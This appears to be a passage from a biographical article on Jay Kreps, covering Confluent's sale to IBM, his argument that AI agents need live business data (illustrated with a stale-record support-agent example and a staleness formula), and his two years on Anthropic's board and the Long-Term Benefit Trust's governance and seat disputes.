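The biggest difference was how much investors would pay for each dollar of revenue. At the offer price, Confluent was worth about 38 times its 2020 revenue. IBM paid about 10 times the revenue of the previous twelve months, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2025). Revenue had grown more than fourfold, but not enough to offset the lower multiple. The fall in the share price therefore reflects the optimism of 2021 at least as much as Kreps's management. He had built a company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue from software that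 its customers could have used for free, but it had never made an annual profit in more than a decade.

### Confluent and Kreps after the sale

Confluent has kept its name. In November 2026, IBM announced new products under the Confluent brand and described Confluent as "an IBM company" (*Confluent Introduces Its Streamhouse Architecture to Power AI With Real-Time Business Context*, 2026). IBM executives credited Confluent with helping their data business grow by 20% over the year, according to Millward's *Confluent Current 2026* (2026). Confluent's own performance is hard to judge from this figure because IBM did not own the company a year earlier. The head of Psyncopate, a firm that helps customers adopt Confluent's software, told Millward that IBM's reach was giving it more influence with large customers. Kreps had predicted this benefit, though Psyncopate has an interest in promoting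 the partnership.

By then Shaun Clowes, Confluent's chief product officer before the sale, was general manager of Confluent and data at IBM. Kreps was still chief executive on the day the deal closed, when he said he was excited to see what the two companies would build together (Confluent, 2026).

Neither company appears to have announced when Kreps stepped down as chief executive, and no reliable source gives a later job for him. Confluent's page for *Executive Summit London*, an event on 18 May 2026, listed him as co-founder and chief executive, as did Palazzolo's chart of Anthropic's leadership at The Information, last updated the same day. Confluent wrote its page before the event, and the chart may have repeated an older job title, so neither is firm evidence that he still held the post in May. Clowes's appointment suggests that Kreps had stopped running Confluent by early November,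 but he could have stayed at IBM in another role.

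## His views on AI and two years on Anthropic's board

In his last years at Confluent, Kreps argued that companies struggling to use AI mostly had a data problem. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, gets general skills from training on a huge body of text. That text doesn't include details such as a customer's order or a shop's stock, so someone has to supply this information, which engineers call context.

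Kreps made this case in October 2025 at Confluent's conference in New Orleans. According to Confluent's *Context-Driven AI Reigned Supreme at Current New Orleans*, he said that success depended on both the model and the context, but most companies had little control over how the models improved. They did control their own data, and getting it right was how they could take a system "from demo to production". He also insisted that the data be live. Many companies still prepared it in batches, which he called "a complete non-starter" for systems that make decisions as part of a business.

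He had learned the general lesson at LinkedIn, where bad data made good algorithms useless. The demand for live data led more directly to Kafka. In Bangalore the same year, Kreps talked about AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other software. He described a simple agent as a small service that takes in events, builds context from them and acts, and pointed out that engineers already built such services on Kafka. According to Frontier Enterprise's *Data streaming in the age of agentic AI*, he also advised companies not to rewrite their old applications for AI. They could instead capture changes from those applications as event streams and let new systems read them.

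### A support agent with an old record

Suppose an online shop copies its order records to an AI support agent's database at 2 a.m. every night. The warehouse ships a customer's parcel at 8 a.m., and at 11 a.m. she asks to cancel. The agent's copy still shows the parcel in the warehouse, so the agent cancels the order and refunds her, and the shop loses the goods and the money. A more capable model could easily make the same mistake, because its record wouldn't show that the parcel had shipped.

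With a log, the warehouse's program would record the dispatch as an event, and another program would update the agent's copy within seconds. The agent could then offer a return instead.

How much this helps depends on how often the record changes. Suppose the record changes at random times, λ times a day on average, and the shop copies it every *T* days. A copy that is *a* days old is still correct with probability e^(−λ*a*). Averaged over ages from 0 to *T*, the share of requests that get an outdated record is 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*).

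For orders that change once a day, a nightly copy is wrong for about 37% of requests and an hourly copy for about 2%. In a shop with 10,000 requests a day, that 2% is still about 200 errors a day, which could be expensive. For a returns policy that changes once a year, even a nightly copy is wrong only about 0.14% of the time.

Kreps gave a similar example at IBM's Think conference on 5 May 2026, where he described an agent that handles complaints about food deliveries. It would combine each complaint with live information about the delivery, the customer and the driver, then decide whether to issue a refund or send a fraud alert. Scott Brokaw, an IBM vice president, said that without such data an agent might go on accepting hundreds or thousands of orders for an item that has sold out, whereas a person who noticed could ring the customer and apologise. IBM's *What it takes to build an AI-ready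 data foundation*, which reports both talks, calls Kreps the chief executive of Confluent, and this is better evidence than the event listings that he still held the post in early May.

### Where live data matters less

The support agent could avoid its mistake without streaming by looking up the order in the shop's main system when the customer writes. That system could also block the cancellation of an order that had already left. Streaming has a clearer advantage when a decision draws on many systems at once, or when the agent must react to an event before anyone asks it to. The food delivery example meets both conditions better than a single order lookup does.

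Many other uses of AI barely depend on live data. A model that translates a manual or summarises a signed contract needs the right document, but it matters little whether that document arrived a second ago or last week.

Kreps's example in Bangalore included both kinds of work. A grocery delivery company collects product lists from many shops, which describe the same goods in different ways. A language model can judge whether two descriptions refer to the same item, choose a category and add tags for advertisers. The company could do this matching overnight, because two descriptions of the same item will still match the next day. But whether a shop has the item in stock can change within minutes. The example is good evidence that AI needs well-organised data from across a business, but weaker evidence that all of it must be live.

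Kreps also had a commercial interest in the argument. At the time of the New Orleans conference, Confluent was promoting its Real-Time Context Engine, a paid service that supplies live data to AI agents. IBM then gave much the same reason for buying Confluent. IBM's software chief, Rob Thomas, said that customers' AI should not act "on data that is hours old", according to Forrester's *Why IBM Paid $11B For Real-Time AI, Not Kafka* (2026).

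The evidence Kreps offered came mostly from customers' experiences. He said at Think that Marriott had used Confluent to combine its guest data, and that the project had brought in more than $250 million in revenue. It is hard to conclude much from this figure without knowing what Marriott would have earned anyway, or whether slightly older data would have worked as well.

Anthropic shared some of this interest. Rachel Lo, its head of applied AI for business customers, spoke at the New Orleans conference while Kreps was on Anthropic's board. She agreed with him about the importance of data, calling the data foundation "the critical piece of the conversation", but said that agents needed historical data as well as live data. She also welcomed the way Confluent's new service brought live data to Claude and other models. Her support is worth something because she worked with companies building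 agents. But it was not independent, since Confluent's product made Claude more useful and Claude gave companies a reason to buy that product.

### How the Trust works

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, who choose and oversee the chief executive. This gives directors strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic's founders thought that AI could do great harm or good to people who had no say in the company, so they changed this arrangement in two ways.

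Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh profit against its stated mission of building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that this legal form gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Stockholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the mission.

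Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to make some directors answerable to someone other than investors. It was designed for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before taking certain major actions.

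The Trust's share of the board was to grow as Anthropic reached set dates and raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It said it was starting gradually partly so that it could correct an experimental design, and partly on the theory that young companies work better with simpler governance. According to TIME, the company had passed the fundraising milestones by May 2024, so the Trust's share was due to rise from one of the five seats to two that July and three that November.

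An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. It could only choose directors, who could then act as a board. Israel added that these directors also owed duties to stockholders. He therefore thought Anthropic was safe from a crisis like the one at OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within days. The same duties limit how differently the Trust's directors can act from the others.

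Stockholders can also change the Trust's rules or powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the design turned out to be flawed, and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, could not vote on such a change in 2024, according to Israel.

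### The appointment

On 29 May 2024 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Kreps to the board. He was the first director the Trust had chosen. The company cited his experience of building and growing technology companies, and said his knowledge of data infrastructure and open-source software would help it develop products for business customers. He joined chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei (Dario's sister), and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

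Anthropic announced at the same time that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research. So the board still had four members, although TIME counted five seats.

Kreps said in the announcement that Anthropic had "contributed groundbreaking safety research to the field" and that he looked forward to working with its leaders and the Trust to "raise the bar for responsible deployment practices". These remarks are polite and general, as new directors' remarks usually are. He did not say which dangers concerned him or when he would want Anthropic to hold back a model. He seems to have made no other public statement on the risks of advanced AI. His conference talks covered "governance", but by that he meant control over a company's data, such as being able to prove where customers' personal details had gone.

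### The dispute over the choice

Shortly before the announcement, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the secrecy around the Trust. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he argued that stockholders might be able to overrule it. He asked Anthropic to publish the agreement behind the Trust and to say whether the Trust had elected any directors, and when.

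The appointment answered part of that question, but commenters on the post disagreed about its timing. One was about 75% confident that Anthropic had missed its schedule and announced Kreps when it did to head off bad publicity, though the commenter guessed that the appointment had been under way for some time. Someone replied, betting that the timing was a coincidence or the result of pressure inside the company.

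There is some evidence of a delay. Anthropic has said that the committee that preceded the Trust was due to elect its first director in 2023. After the OpenAI crisis that November, the spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "presently" elected one of the five seats, but it named nobody until the following May. However, Anthropic had redesigned the committee in the meantime, and having the right to fill a seat did not mean the Trust had to do so by a certain date. None of this shows that the post prompted the announcement. Stein-Perlman found the schedule that TIME published encouraging and said he no longer cared about seeing the milestones.

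Stein-Perlman was more worried about expertise. Two of the original trustees had left by then: Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who went to work for the US government. Stein-Perlman considered them the Trust's two AI safety experts. He thought it "maybe quite concerning" if the Trust was losing such people and also appointing directors from outside the field. Another comment in the discussion expressed regret that nobody focused on safety had taken Muehlhauser's place.

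In the announcement of Kreps's appointment, Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, said Kreps would guide Anthropic through its coming growth while upholding its commitment to safe AI. In January 2026, when two more of the original trustees left, Anthropic (2026) quoted Shah as saying that Kreps and Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the Trust had also chosen, had "strengthened Anthropic's governance". Shah was judging the Trust's own decisions and gave no examples.

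A director can be useful without being a safety researcher. Anthropic argued that it could do good safety research only if it could afford to build leading models, and Kreps knew far more than most people about selling complicated software to large companies. Dario Amodei and other executives could explain the technical risks to him. But a board also has to notice when executives are wrong, which is harder for a director who relies on them to explain the risks. Boards do not usually publish how each director votes, so outsiders can't tell whether Kreps ever challenged the company on safety.

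The Trust drew the same criticism after he left. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### Resignation and the empty seat

The Trust gained a board majority later than the 2024 schedule suggested. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the seven-member board. That majority is four directors, so the Trust would lose it if any one of them left.

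Kreps announced his resignation on LinkedIn on 22 May, a week short of two years after his appointment. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum author loops (2026) links to his post but only presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest, which suggests that Kreps did not give a reason. A conflict is plausible, because IBM had owned Confluent since March and also sells AI software. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed its first confidential papers ten days after he resigned. Kreps may have had other reasons to leave then, and no public information settles why he did.

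His departure left six directors, and the Trust had appointed three of them. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the board's makeup later that year, reached the same count but had trouble identifying the Trust's third appointee. Hastings and Narasimhan were certainly two of the three, and the other was either Daniela Amodei or Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft who joined the board in February 2026. When Anthropic announced that Liddell was joining, it did not say who had appointed him.

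Kingston first took Liddell to be the Trust's choice, then accepted Stein-Perlman's suggestion that Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei instead. On this view, the Trust gained control of her seat in November 2024 and left her in it. But loops reached the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which gives two board seats to common stockholders, one to preferred stockholders and four to the Trust. If the Amodeis hold the two common seats and Razavi the preferred one, Liddell must hold one of the Trust's.

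| Who holds the disputed Trust seat? | Directors in the Trust's seats | Directors in stockholders' seats |
|---|---|---|
| Liddell (loops) | Hastings, Narasimhan, Liddell | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi |
| Daniela Amodei (Stein-Perlman) | Hastings, Narasimhan, Daniela Amodei | Dario Amodei, Razavi, Liddell |

loops's account fits the announced majority and has the firmer basis, but it depends on the assumption that both Amodeis hold common seats. The answer matters because a majority that relied on the company's president, who is also the chief executive's sister, would be much less independent than one made up of outsiders.

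Either way, the vacancy changed how a board vote split along these lines could end. With Kreps or a successor in place, the Trust's directors could win by four votes to three. With six directors the vote would be tied, and loops found that the chief executive could then break the tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So if the Trust's three directors wanted to delay a new model and the other three wanted to release it, Dario Amodei could break the tie in favour of release.

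He presumably could not use the casting vote on his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest. But a tied motion would normally fail, so he would keep his job anyway. These cases are hypothetical. Directors can vote with either side, and there is no public evidence that the board tied on anything while the seat was empty.

The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by appointing a director, but the seat was still vacant on 7 October, more than four months after Kreps left. The Trust itself was down to three of its five trustees after the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined in January, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. The astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs became the fourth trustee in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The shortage of trustees may help explain the delay, though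 three people could presumably still have chosen a director.

The prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which counts empty seats as well as filled ones. It also gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

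Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. By then the Trust had the right to appoint four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decided the other three, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It is unclear whether the Trust had chosen a successor to Kreps before the flotation. If it had not, the Trust and the founders would each have had three directors on the board.
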